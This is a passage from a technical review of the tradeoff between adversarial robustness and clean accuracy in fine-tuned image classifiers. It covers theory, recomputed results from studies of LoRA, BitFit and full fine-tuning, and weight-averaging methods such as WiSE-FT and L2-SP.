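Overall, the robust classifier loses only a little over two points of standard accuracy and gains about as much robust accuracy. But it misses almost two thirds of the rare class even when nobody attacks it. In a lesion dataset dominated by benign moles, that class might be melanoma. The effect can be more drastic with three classes. Dobriban and colleagues show that when the middle of three overlapping classes makes up 30% of inputs and the outer two 35% each, a classifier can become more robust by never predicting the middle class.

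### Whether the conflict is avoidable

In the two-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack makes the weak features of one class indistinguishable from those of the other, which removes some of the information about the class. Ordinary photographs seem different, because people easily recognise slightly altered ones. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, takes this as evidence that robust classifiers exist and proposes that the models in use may be too simple to be robust.

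Nakkiran's first example has n features, each of which equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can take the sign of their sum. With n = 100,000, the sum is about 2,000 in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000, and Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust here. Simply rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. This would not work on the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, because they vary continuously and rounding could not recover their original values.

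Rounding is a small addition to a classifier, but Nakkiran also constructed a task in which robustness requires far more computation than accuracy. Each input contains the data for a hard computation and the answer, written as a number so small that the attacker can erase it. A classifier can be perfectly accurate on clean inputs by reading the answer, but a robust classifier has to do the computation, which can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the input.

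This explanation is less convincing for full fine-tuning, because a large image model is far more flexible than a linear classifier. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) show that when a classifier can draw a boundary of any shape, the robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order √ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, or order ε if the latter is smooth enough. The loss in clean accuracy depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries.

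Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from every training picture in four datasets to the nearest picture of another class. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair differed by 0.212 in some colour value, or 54 steps out of 255, while the usual attack limit is 8 steps. After setting aside a few duplicated or very noisy pictures, they found that classes in the other three datasets were also further apart than the attack limit.

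If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by choosing the class that contains the nearest possible picture. An attacker who moves a picture by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic. The two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' data lack this separation because they follow normal distributions, which extend indefinitely and so overlap.

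However, the rule requires knowing every possible picture of each class, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. Their datasets also show digits and everyday objects. Separation is less certain in dermatology, where two lesions can look nearly identical but have different diagnoses. Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features and would lose it when robust training removes those features.

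If a robust and accurate classifier exists, training has so far failed to find it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor generalisation from training pictures to new ones. A CIFAR-10 network that they trained with TRADES was flexible enough to reach a robust accuracy of 94.3% on its training pictures, but it reached only 46.6% on test pictures. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the test figure to 49.0% and clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. Ordinary training still had the highest clean accuracy, 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on SVHN with dropout. The robust accuracies were measured with a ten-step PGD attack, so the true values may be lower.

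### Too little data

Robustness seems to need more training data than accuracy does. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a result by Schmidt and colleagues that, for two classes with normally distributed inputs, robust generalisation needs about √d/log d times as many examples as ordinary generalisation, where d is the number of input values. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, that is roughly 33 times as many, ignoring constants. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

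A shortage of data can also cause robust training to reduce clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved this for linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showing that it can happen even when a perfect predictor exists and every altered training example has the correct answer.

A version of their three-feature example shows why adding correct examples can do harm. The true rule is y = x₁, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 0). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 0. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 0). Adding the correct example (1, 1, 0), with the answer 1, changes the smallest fitting weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second is 0.5 when it should be 0. If the second feature varies much more than the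 first in the test data, the new mistake adds more error than the improvement removes. For example, if the features are uncorrelated and the mean square is 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

This harm disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduces clean accuracy less as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small training sets, especially of digits, and reduced it on larger ones, which looks like the opposite trend. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a result by Min and colleagues that is compatible with both findings. Under a weak attack, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks and finally vanishes, but it persists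 with any amount of data if the attack is strong enough to change the right answer.

Labelled medical photographs are expensive, but unlabelled ones can partly replace them. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a procedure called robust self-training, which has two steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second model robustly on the original data and the newly labelled inputs, which keeps its answers close to those of the first model.

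For linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that the second model's clean error is never higher than the first's and that its robust error equals its clean error, which eliminates the tradeoff. In neural networks, the tradeoff became smaller. The CIFAR-10 results below are for attacks limited to 8/255, and robust self-training used 500,000 additional unlabelled images.

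| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improves both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is still 3.4 points lower than that of ordinary training. For rotated and shifted images, it beat ordinary training on both measures, with 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.1% robust accuracy compared with 94.6% and 0.2%. The conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore depends on how the images are altered as well as on the data.

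Newer work shows that limited data can also force a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies the best guarantee any learning method can give from n examples on the least favourable data that meet certain conditions. For a range of attack sizes, a method with the best guarantee for clean error cannot also have the best guarantee for robust error. Accepting a higher clean error improves the robust guarantee up to a point, after which the conflict disappears. Because these guarantees cover the least favourable data, a particular dataset may be much more favourable.

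### Pretrained and low-rank models

All the results so far concern classifiers that learn one task from scratch. A developer who fine-tunes starts with a model that someone else pretrained, and its robustness may depend on that pretraining. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied this dependence for a simplified transformer whose attention layers contain no nonlinear function.

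The model learns in context, using N labelled examples of a task to classify one new input without any change to its weights. Each task has two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs, and the tasks differ by a random rotation. In adversarial pretraining, an attacker alters the new input in every task but leaves the examples clean. Kumano proved that a sufficiently deep model pretrained this way approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks, given only clean examples. Ordinary pretraining cannot achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

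Robust pretraining can still reduce clean accuracy. If a feature has mean ±μ and variance σ², and the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives it a weight proportional to μ/σ². In Kumano's formula for the best robust classifier, the weight is proportional to μ/(σ² + τ), where τ grows with how far the attacker can move the input. Suppose that one feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is small but reliable, so the most accurate classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.51 reduces that accuracy to almost zero. The best robust classifier gives the first feature five times the weight of the second, and is right 84.6% of the time on clean inputs and 69.1% of the time under the same attack.

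The second feature is non-robust in the sense of Tsipras and colleagues, although this example has only one such feature. The example also limits the result for balanced classes, which avoid a conflict in the basic model of Dobriban and colleagues because every direction there has the same variance. Kumano's theorem is encouraging for fine-tuning adversarially pretrained models, but it assumes that the weights stay fixed after pretraining, so it doesn't establish how much of the robustness would survive further training on clean data.

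Theory about low-rank updates mostly addresses attacks on the training data rather than changes to test inputs. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning when an attacker tampers with the training data. Its analysis and experiments indicate that LoRA better resists backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in the training examples to control the model's answers later. LoRA was more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which aims only to make the model worse. Neither finding predicts how a LoRA model trained on clean data will respond to an altered test photograph.

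### A toy model of fine-tuning and its correction

Li and colleagues do address altered test inputs. Before their experiments, they extend the model of Tsipras and colleagues to argue that updating more weights makes a classifier rely on weaker features. The pretrained classifier gives the strong feature no weight and each of the d weak features a weight of 1/d. Fine-tuning adds 1/d to the weights of k of these weak features. The classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum.

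For the correct class, the sum has a mean of η(d + k)/d. Li and colleagues give its variance as (d + k)/d². An accuracy of 99% requires a mean of at least 2.33 standard deviations, which leads to

η ≥ 2.33/√(d + k)

Under this formula, the features can be weaker when k is larger. Li and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning, where k = d, can reach high accuracy by combining many features that are each only weakly related to the class, and that this makes the model more vulnerable.

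The variance is wrong. It would be correct if the k updates multiplied k new, independent features, but they multiply features that are already in the sum. Each updated feature has a total weight of 2/d, and doubling a weight quadruples its contribution to the variance. The k updated features contribute 4/d² each and the other d − k contribute 1/d² each, so

variance = 4k/d² + (d − k)/d² = (d + 3k)/d²

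and the requirement becomes

η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k)/(d + k)

| Weights updated, out of 10,000 | Smallest η, published formula | Smallest η, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 1,000 | 0.0222 | 0.0242 |
| 3,333 | 0.0202 | 0.0247 |
| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

The features need to be just as strong when all the weights are updated as when none are, because doubling every weight doubles the sum without changing its sign, so the predictions stay the same. When only some of the weights are updated, the features need to be slightly stronger, which is the opposite of the published conclusion. This is because equal weights are best for equally informative features, and a partial update makes the weights unequal.

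Even with the variance corrected, the number of weights the developer updates does not affect how large an attack must be to reduce the classifier to guessing. An attack of size ε changes the mean of the sum to (η − ε)(d + k)/d, which reaches zero at ε = η for every k. Fine-tuning cannot change η, because η is a property of the data.

A different toy model might support the idea, such as one where pretraining puts most of the weight on the strong feature and fine-tuning then shifts it to the weak ones. Clean accuracy would rise and robust accuracy would eventually fall, as the bound of Tsipras and colleagues requires. But that bound depends on the accuracy the classifier reaches, not on the number of trained weights, so it gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be less robust than LoRA at equal clean accuracy. Li and colleagues' measurements on ViT-Base do not use the formula, so the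 error does not affect them.

### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a sounder argument about which weights to train, based on distribution shift. It compares full fine-tuning with linear probing in a network of two linear layers. The first layer, B, turns the input into features, and the second, the head v, turns the features into an answer. When the training data cover only some directions of the input space, gradient descent changes B in those directions and leaves it at its pretrained values in all others, while the head adapts to the changed features.

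A case with two input numbers and a single feature shows the consequence. Let the true rule be y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and let the pretrained feature be x₁ + x₂, which is ideal, since the correct answer is always twice the feature. All the training inputs have x₂ = 0. Three ways of training give different results:

- **Linear probing** keeps the feature and learns a head of 2. The model is right everywhere, including where x₂ is not zero.
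- **Full fine-tuning** starts with a head of 0 and trains both layers together. In the limit of very small steps, the feature becomes 1.60x₁ + x₂ and the head 1.25. The model predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right for all training inputs and wrong elsewhere.
- **Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning** starts the second stage with a head of 2. The training error is already zero, so nothing changes and the model stays right everywhere.

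In practice, pretrained features are imperfect, and full fine-tuning can improve them for the new task. Kumar and colleagues therefore expected full fine-tuning to do better than linear probing on data like the training data and worse under a large shift. Across ten image datasets with distribution shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar data, compared with 83% for linear probing, but 59% on shifted data, compared with 66%. The two-stage method avoided this tradeoff, beating full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

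The argument holds only when the pretrained features are good and the distribution shift is large. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data when the shift was small, as between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set in the same style. It could also do better under a larger shift when the pretrained features were worse.

Feature distortion does not explain vulnerability to attacks. In the example above, the fully fine-tuned model has the distorted feature and does worse under distribution shift, but it is less sensitive to small deliberate changes. An attacker who can change both input numbers by ε can shift its prediction by only 3.25ε, compared with 4ε for the linear probe.

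## Experiments on which weights change and how far

Theory gives no reason to expect that training fewer of a model's weights will in itself make it more robust. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by applying seven fine-tuning methods, from linear probing to full fine-tuning, to the same ViT-Base model. They attacked the fine-tuned models on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), Caltech-256, CUB-200 (200 species of bird) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). They tested distribution shift on a sixth dataset, DomainNet, which has pictures in six styles. The study included 231 models, enough for three for each of the 77 combinations of a method with one of the five datasets or six styles.

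The researchers tested each model many times during training, about 2,100 times under attack and 2,000 times under distribution shift. Testing and fine-tuning together took almost 6,000 GPU hours. To save time, they used PGD, with a limit of ε = 1/255, instead of a stronger but slower attack.

### The rise and fall of robust accuracy

On Caltech-256, robust accuracy with BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning peaked at about 25% near step 400 and ended at about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. By the end, the attack caused errors on roughly eight of every nine images the model otherwise classified correctly. The final model is more accurate on clean images than the model at step 400 but less robust, so choosing between them involves a tradeoff.

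Robust accuracy also rose and then fell on the other datasets, but the fall was steeper on some than on others. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robust accuracy fell sharply over the last ten points of clean accuracy, so a developer who wanted the most robust stage would have to give up about ten points of clean accuracy. Li and colleagues also tried Places365, a dataset of about 1.8 million pictures of places, but clean accuracy reached only about 50% and robust accuracy stayed below 5%, too low to reveal a trend.

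Li and colleagues attribute the steeper losses to the difficulty of the tasks. Two bird species may differ only in small details, so a model has to rely on finer and more fragile features to tell them apart. This explanation fits the theory of robust and non-robust features, but the study did not measure which features the models used. The datasets also differ in image size and the number of images per class, and either difference could have contributed to the steeper losses.

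Overfitting is another possible cause. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) finds that models that predict a number instead of a class can become more vulnerable to attack when they fit the training data too closely. But ordinary overfitting also lowers accuracy on clean test data, and in Li and colleagues' experiments that accuracy was still rising while robust accuracy fell.

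### Comparing the seven methods

The table below gives Li and colleagues' figures for the area under each method's Pareto frontier, where larger is better.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | Compacter | IA3 | LoRA | Adapter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.116 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
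| Caltech-256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.274 |
| CUB-200 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.111 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

BitFit has the largest area on the two CIFAR datasets and Compacter on the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that training only the biases is enough for simple tasks, while harder tasks need changes around the attention layers. However, BitFit comes second to Compacter on all three harder datasets, each time by 0.01, the smallest difference two-decimal figures can show. BitFit therefore does not seem to be suited only to simple tasks.

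LoRA and Adapter also change the model around its attention layers, but on Caltech-256 they have the two smallest areas, below full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues say that these two methods preserve robustness better on this dataset because their robust accuracy declines more gradually. However, the area also depends on the height of the peak and cannot exceed a method's highest robust accuracy. BitFit must therefore have peaked above 33% on Caltech-256 and Compacter above 34%, so the 25% quoted earlier is only a rough figure. On the other four datasets, LoRA has a larger area than full fine-tuning. Adapter's area is larger than full fine-tuning's on the CIFAR datasets, equal on Stanford Dogs and smaller on CUB-200.

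On Stanford Dogs, Li and colleagues trained Adapter and Compacter with the same learning rate and weight decay, whereas most other comparisons in the table involve different learning rates. Both methods also insert layers in the same places and shrink the signal by the same factor. Compacter's area is 0.09 and Adapter's is 0.05, so the location of the trained weights cannot explain the difference. Compacter trains far fewer weights (0.07% of the model's total, against 2.03%), but that is not enough to explain the difference either, because IA3 also trains 0.07% and has an area of 0.05, and linear probing trains the fewest weights of all and has the smallest area.

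A supplementary test supports the same conclusion. It varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 20, the size of the adapters, and whether training changed the attention layers or the feed-forward networks. None of these was consistently related to the finished models' robust accuracy, which was low in every case. The choice of method therefore seems to matter mainly to developers who stop training early. On Caltech-256, models trained to the end lose most of their robustness regardless of the method.

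Li and colleagues also express some of the areas as percentages above or below the average of the seven methods. Recomputing the percentages from their table shows that several are wrong.

| Method and dataset | Percentage in the text | Percentage from the table |
|---|---|---|
| BitFit, CIFAR-10 | 75% above | 81.5% above |
| BitFit, CIFAR-100 | 81.5% above | 75% above |
| Compacter, Caltech-256 | 57.5% above | 24% above |
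| Compacter, Stanford Dogs | 24% above | 57.5% above |
| Compacter, CUB-200 | 34.6% above | 34.6% above |
| Full fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 | 20% below | 30% below |

The text swaps the two CIFAR figures, and also those for Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs. The preprint and the published conference paper contain the same errors, and both abstracts give the 57.5% figure for Caltech-256. Compacter's lead on Caltech-256 is thus less than half what the abstracts suggest. Its largest relative lead is on Stanford Dogs, where every area is below 0.1, so rounding has a large effect on percentages.

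Li and colleagues correctly report that full fine-tuning is below average on all five datasets, but it is only about 5% below on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, where it ranks fourth of seven. They also say that linear probing and full fine-tuning have the smallest areas on CUB-200, but Adapter has a smaller area than either.

### Inherited vulnerability and stronger attacks

All of these results come from one pretrained model, so they cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. An older study, *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021), compared fine-tuned models with models that had no pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller network of a different type, on seven datasets in three ways. They attacked the models with ten steps of PGD and an ε of 0.5, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255, which is half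 the limit that Li and colleagues allow. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, linear probing | Pretrained, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% | 86.5% / 3.4% | 89.8% / 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 56.0% | 88.0% / 8.2% | 92.0% / 27.9% |
| Cars | 74.5% / 53.6% | 41.9% / 0.1% | 81.3% / 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% | 78.5% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 1.3% |

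Compared with training from scratch, pretraining followed by full fine-tuning traded about 25 points of robust accuracy for 29 points of clean accuracy on Pets. On CIFAR-10, it lost 56 points of robust accuracy and gained almost no clean accuracy. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both measures on all seven datasets, so there was no tradeoff between those two methods. It also had a larger area than linear probing on all five of Li and colleagues' datasets, so its advantage over linear probing is the finding with the broadest support across the two studies.

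Zhang, Sang and colleagues looked for the source of the vulnerability by computing universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model when added to almost any picture. Patterns computed on the pretrained model also fooled the fine-tuned models but had little effect on the models trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned models had evidently inherited some of their weaknesses from the pretrained model.

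Li and colleagues start from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that pretrained features are relatively robust and fine-tuning adds fragile ones. If so, linear probing should be among the more robust methods, because it leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Instead it has the smallest area on three of the five datasets, although its lower clean accuracy may be partly responsible. A model could both inherit some fragile features and learn others late in training.

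The 2021 study also tested the models with AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, and got very different results at the same ε. For full fine-tuning, robust accuracy dropped from 15.7% under PGD to 1.0% under AutoAttack on Pets, and from 18.6% to 2.5% on Cars. On Flowers, the model trained from scratch was more robust than the fine-tuned model under PGD (56.0% against 27.9%) but less robust under AutoAttack (3.5% against 11.4%). Li and colleagues justify using PGD by saying that it gives reliable estimates for models without defences, but none of the models in the table above had a defence.

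The areas Li and colleagues report may therefore be much too large, and a stronger attack could change their ranking of the methods, especially where methods differ by only 0.01. Robust accuracy would probably still fall during training.

The comparison also applies only to very small attacks. With an ε of 2 on the same scale, ten steps of PGD reduced the robust accuracy of the fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 models to 0.24% or less on every dataset. If ViT-Base behaves similarly, all seven methods would have robust accuracy near zero at the limits of 4/255 or 8/255 that are common elsewhere.

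### Accuracy under distribution shift

DomainNet contains almost 587,000 images in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one style and tested it on the other five. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose early in training and then levelled off somewhat below clean accuracy. Clean accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar styles both declined slightly at the end, which Li and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Neither fell as sharply as accuracy under attack, so a developer who stopped training early to keep a model robust to attack would gain little accuracy on unfamiliar styles.

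Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy on unfamiliar styles, at 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61%. The other methods were close to full fine-tuning. Linear probing's low score seems to contradict the 2022 study of feature distortion, in which it did better than full fine-tuning under large shifts. Which of the two does better depends partly on how good the pretrained features are for the task. It also depends on which stage of training is tested. Li and colleagues' averages use the best stage of each run, which hides any later decline.

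They also found that models trained on photographs did worse on unfamiliar styles (64%) than models trained on infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%). But each average excludes the style the model was trained on, so the averages cover different tests. The average for models trained on photographs excludes photographs, which are probably the easiest style for a model that saw mostly photographs in pretraining, while the average for models trained on quick drawings excludes what is probably the hardest style.

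Other researchers did see robustness to distribution shift disappear during fine-tuning, but they measured it differently. Accuracy on shifted data usually follows a straight line when plotted against clean accuracy for many models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) calls a model's height above this line its effective robustness. Models pretrained on large datasets rose above the line during fine-tuning but were back on it by the end.

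Suppose the line predicts accuracy on shifted data to be 20 points below clean accuracy. A model with 70% clean and 58% shifted accuracy then has an effective robustness of 8 points. If further training raises these accuracies to 88% and 68%, effective robustness falls to zero even though shifted accuracy has improved. The plateau on DomainNet and the vanishing effective robustness are therefore compatible. In this example, the developer should still prefer the later model because it is more accurate on both kinds of data.

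Fine-tuning does sometimes reduce accuracy on other data, however. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) tested models that reconstruct medical images from incomplete scans. The researchers trained a model on a diverse collection of scans and then fine-tuned it separately on each of four new datasets. Every time, the model improved on the new dataset and got worse on all the others. Its performance could fall because it could already do the task on the other data before fine-tuning. In the DomainNet experiments, ViT-Base started without a trained head for the categories, so its accuracy was near zero on every style and could only rise.

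In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tracked models that match pictures with text, which can also lose abilities during fine-tuning. In one test, the models had to match birds to descriptions of their appearance without being given the species' names. In one run on CUB-200, this ability peaked around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) for species that were not in the training data, but the model kept improving at recognising the training species by name until epoch 60. Choosing the final model by its accuracy on the training species would have missed the earlier peak.

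Across many runs, the further the weights moved after such a peak, the more accuracy the model tended to lose on the unfamiliar data. This is only a correlation, since weights also tend to move further in longer training runs. But it suggests that a developer might recover some of the lost accuracy by moving the weights partway back.

### Averaging fine-tuned and pretrained weights

The best-known way to do this is WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). A zero-shot model can do a task without having trained on it. CLIP, for example, classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. The developer fine-tunes such a model in the ordinary way and then averages each weight with its original value:

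θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number from 0 to 1. An α of 0 gives the pretrained model and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Trying another value requires no further training.

To see why an average might be better than either of the two models, suppose that a model's output changes in proportion to its weights. Averaging the weights then also averages the outputs:

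f(x; θ_α) ≈ (1 − α) · f(x; θ₀) + α · f(x; θ₁)

In a hypothetical task with two classes, a positive output means a right answer. On a photograph like those in the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model might give −0.5 and the fine-tuned model 3. On a sketch, the pretrained model might give 2 and the fine-tuned model −1. Each model gets one picture wrong. With α = 0.5, the outputs are 1.25 and 0.5, so the averaged model gets both right. This works because, on each picture, the model that is right is more confident than the model that is wrong.

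In real networks, averaging two separately trained models usually gives a model no better than an untrained one. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the pretrained weights, and in the 2021 paper's experiments, accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. WiSE-FT was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning under distribution shift and remained highly accurate on familiar data, so it can reduce or even remove the tradeoff.

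A model such as ViT-Base has no head for the new task, so there is no zero-shot model to average with. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) gets around this by first training a head with linear probing. The lesion classifier's developer could do the same, then fully fine-tune the model and average the weights from before and after full fine-tuning.

### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

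L2-SP, from *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018), keeps the weights near their starting point during training instead of moving them back afterwards. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance from the pretrained weights:

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (δ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

In this formula, δ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *RoFt-Mol*, a comparison of fine-tuning methods for models that predict the properties of molecules, show that L2-SP is also a form of averaging. The argument is easiest to follow for a single weight w. Let w₀ be its pretrained value and w₁ the value that full fine-tuning would reach. Near w₁, the loss is roughly a parabola with curvature h, so L2-SP minimises

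(h/2)(w − w₁)² + (δ/2)(w − w₀)²

At the minimum, the slope is zero:

h(w − w₁) + δ(w − w₀) = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (1 − α) · w₀ + α · w₁, where α = h/(h + δ)

This is the WiSE-FT formula, except that α depends on each weight's curvature. Suppose δ = 1. A weight with a curvature of 9, which strongly affects the loss on the new task, has an α of 0.9 and moves nine tenths of the way to its fine-tuned value. A weight with a curvature of 0.25 has an α of 0.2 and moves only one fifth of the way. L2-SP therefore loses less performance on the new task than WiSE-FT would for the same total movement, because it mainly holds back the weights that matter least to that task.

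For a whole network, the same calculation applies along the eigenvectors of the matrix of curvatures, which are particular combinations of weights. The result is exact only if the loss is quadratic. Real losses are not quadratic, and the approximation may be poor if the pretrained weights are far from the fine-tuned ones. The formula also describes only the loss on the fine-tuning task, so the weights L2-SP holds back may not be the ones that other abilities depend on.

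Liu, Zou and colleagues use the result to design DWiSE-FT. Like WiSE-FT, it averages the weights after training, but with a separate α for each layer, set by gradient descent on validation data. This gives the developer some of L2-SP's flexibility without retraining the model for each value of δ.

### Evidence for and against

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested these methods on twelve datasets. Some were for predicting a yes-or-no property of a molecule, such as whether it is toxic, and others a number, such as its solubility. The experiments cover distribution shift, because the test molecules were sometimes larger than the training molecules or had a different basic structure. They also cover scarce data, but not perturbations. When models pretrained without labels were fine-tuned on only 50 or 100 examples, WiSE-FT performed best on the yes-or-no tasks and L2-SP on the numerical ones.

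DWiSE-FT had a lower error than WiSE-FT in 20 of 24 numerical comparisons with few training examples, tied in one and did worse in three. The largest improvement was in predicting the solubility of larger molecules after training on 50 smaller ones, where the typical error fell from 2.62 to 1.49.

With full training sets, averaging made little difference. The scores below are means over the eight yes-or-no datasets. Each is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Mole-BERT is pretrained without labels and Graphium-Toy with them.

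| Method | Mole-BERT, new structures | Mole-BERT, larger molecules | Graphium-Toy, new structures | Graphium-Toy, larger molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.8 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 73.6 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| L2-SP | 73.1 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| Training one encoder layer and the head | 73.3 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 74.4 |

WiSE-FT is within about half a point of full fine-tuning in every column. On Graphium-Toy, L2-SP is several points worse than full fine-tuning, while training only the head and one encoder layer is about two points better. Which weights are trained can therefore matter more than how far they move, and the best choice depends on the pretraining.

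L2-SP also has mixed results on images. The 2018 paper recommends it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning, but *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports that it did worse than an ordinary penalty that pulls weights towards zero on datasets unlike ImageNet. If the pretrained features suit a task badly, staying close to them hurts performance. This may apply to dermatoscopic photographs, which look very different from everyday pictures.

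WiSE-FT has a similar limitation, because it can only recover abilities that the pretrained model had. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* includes a test on Camelyon, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue samples. Zero-shot CLIP scored 50.5% on familiar data and 51.6% on shifted data, which is close to chance, so averaging its weights with those of a fine-tuned model can restore little medical knowledge.

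Averaging can also fail when fine-tuning has changed the weights in an unusual way. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes models on partly masked images. The researchers found that averaging the resulting weights with the pretrained ones did not bring the usual benefit at middle values of α. They suggest that their training had moved the model out of the region where every point on the straight line between the two sets of weights is a good model.

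*CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence against averaging. The team studied forgetting, the loss of abilities unrelated to the new task. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach a navigation task to Qwen3-VL-2B, which takes pictures and text. They then averaged its weights with the original ones and tested the resulting models on the new task and on ten older benchmarks, two of which are in the table.

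| α | Navigation (new task) | Counting objects | Questions about real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 3.5% | 82.5% | 58.4% |
| 0.3 | 20.0% | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 78.6% | 38.3% |
| 0.6 | 71.5% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| 0.9 | 64.7% | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 78.7% | 71.3% | 59.2% |

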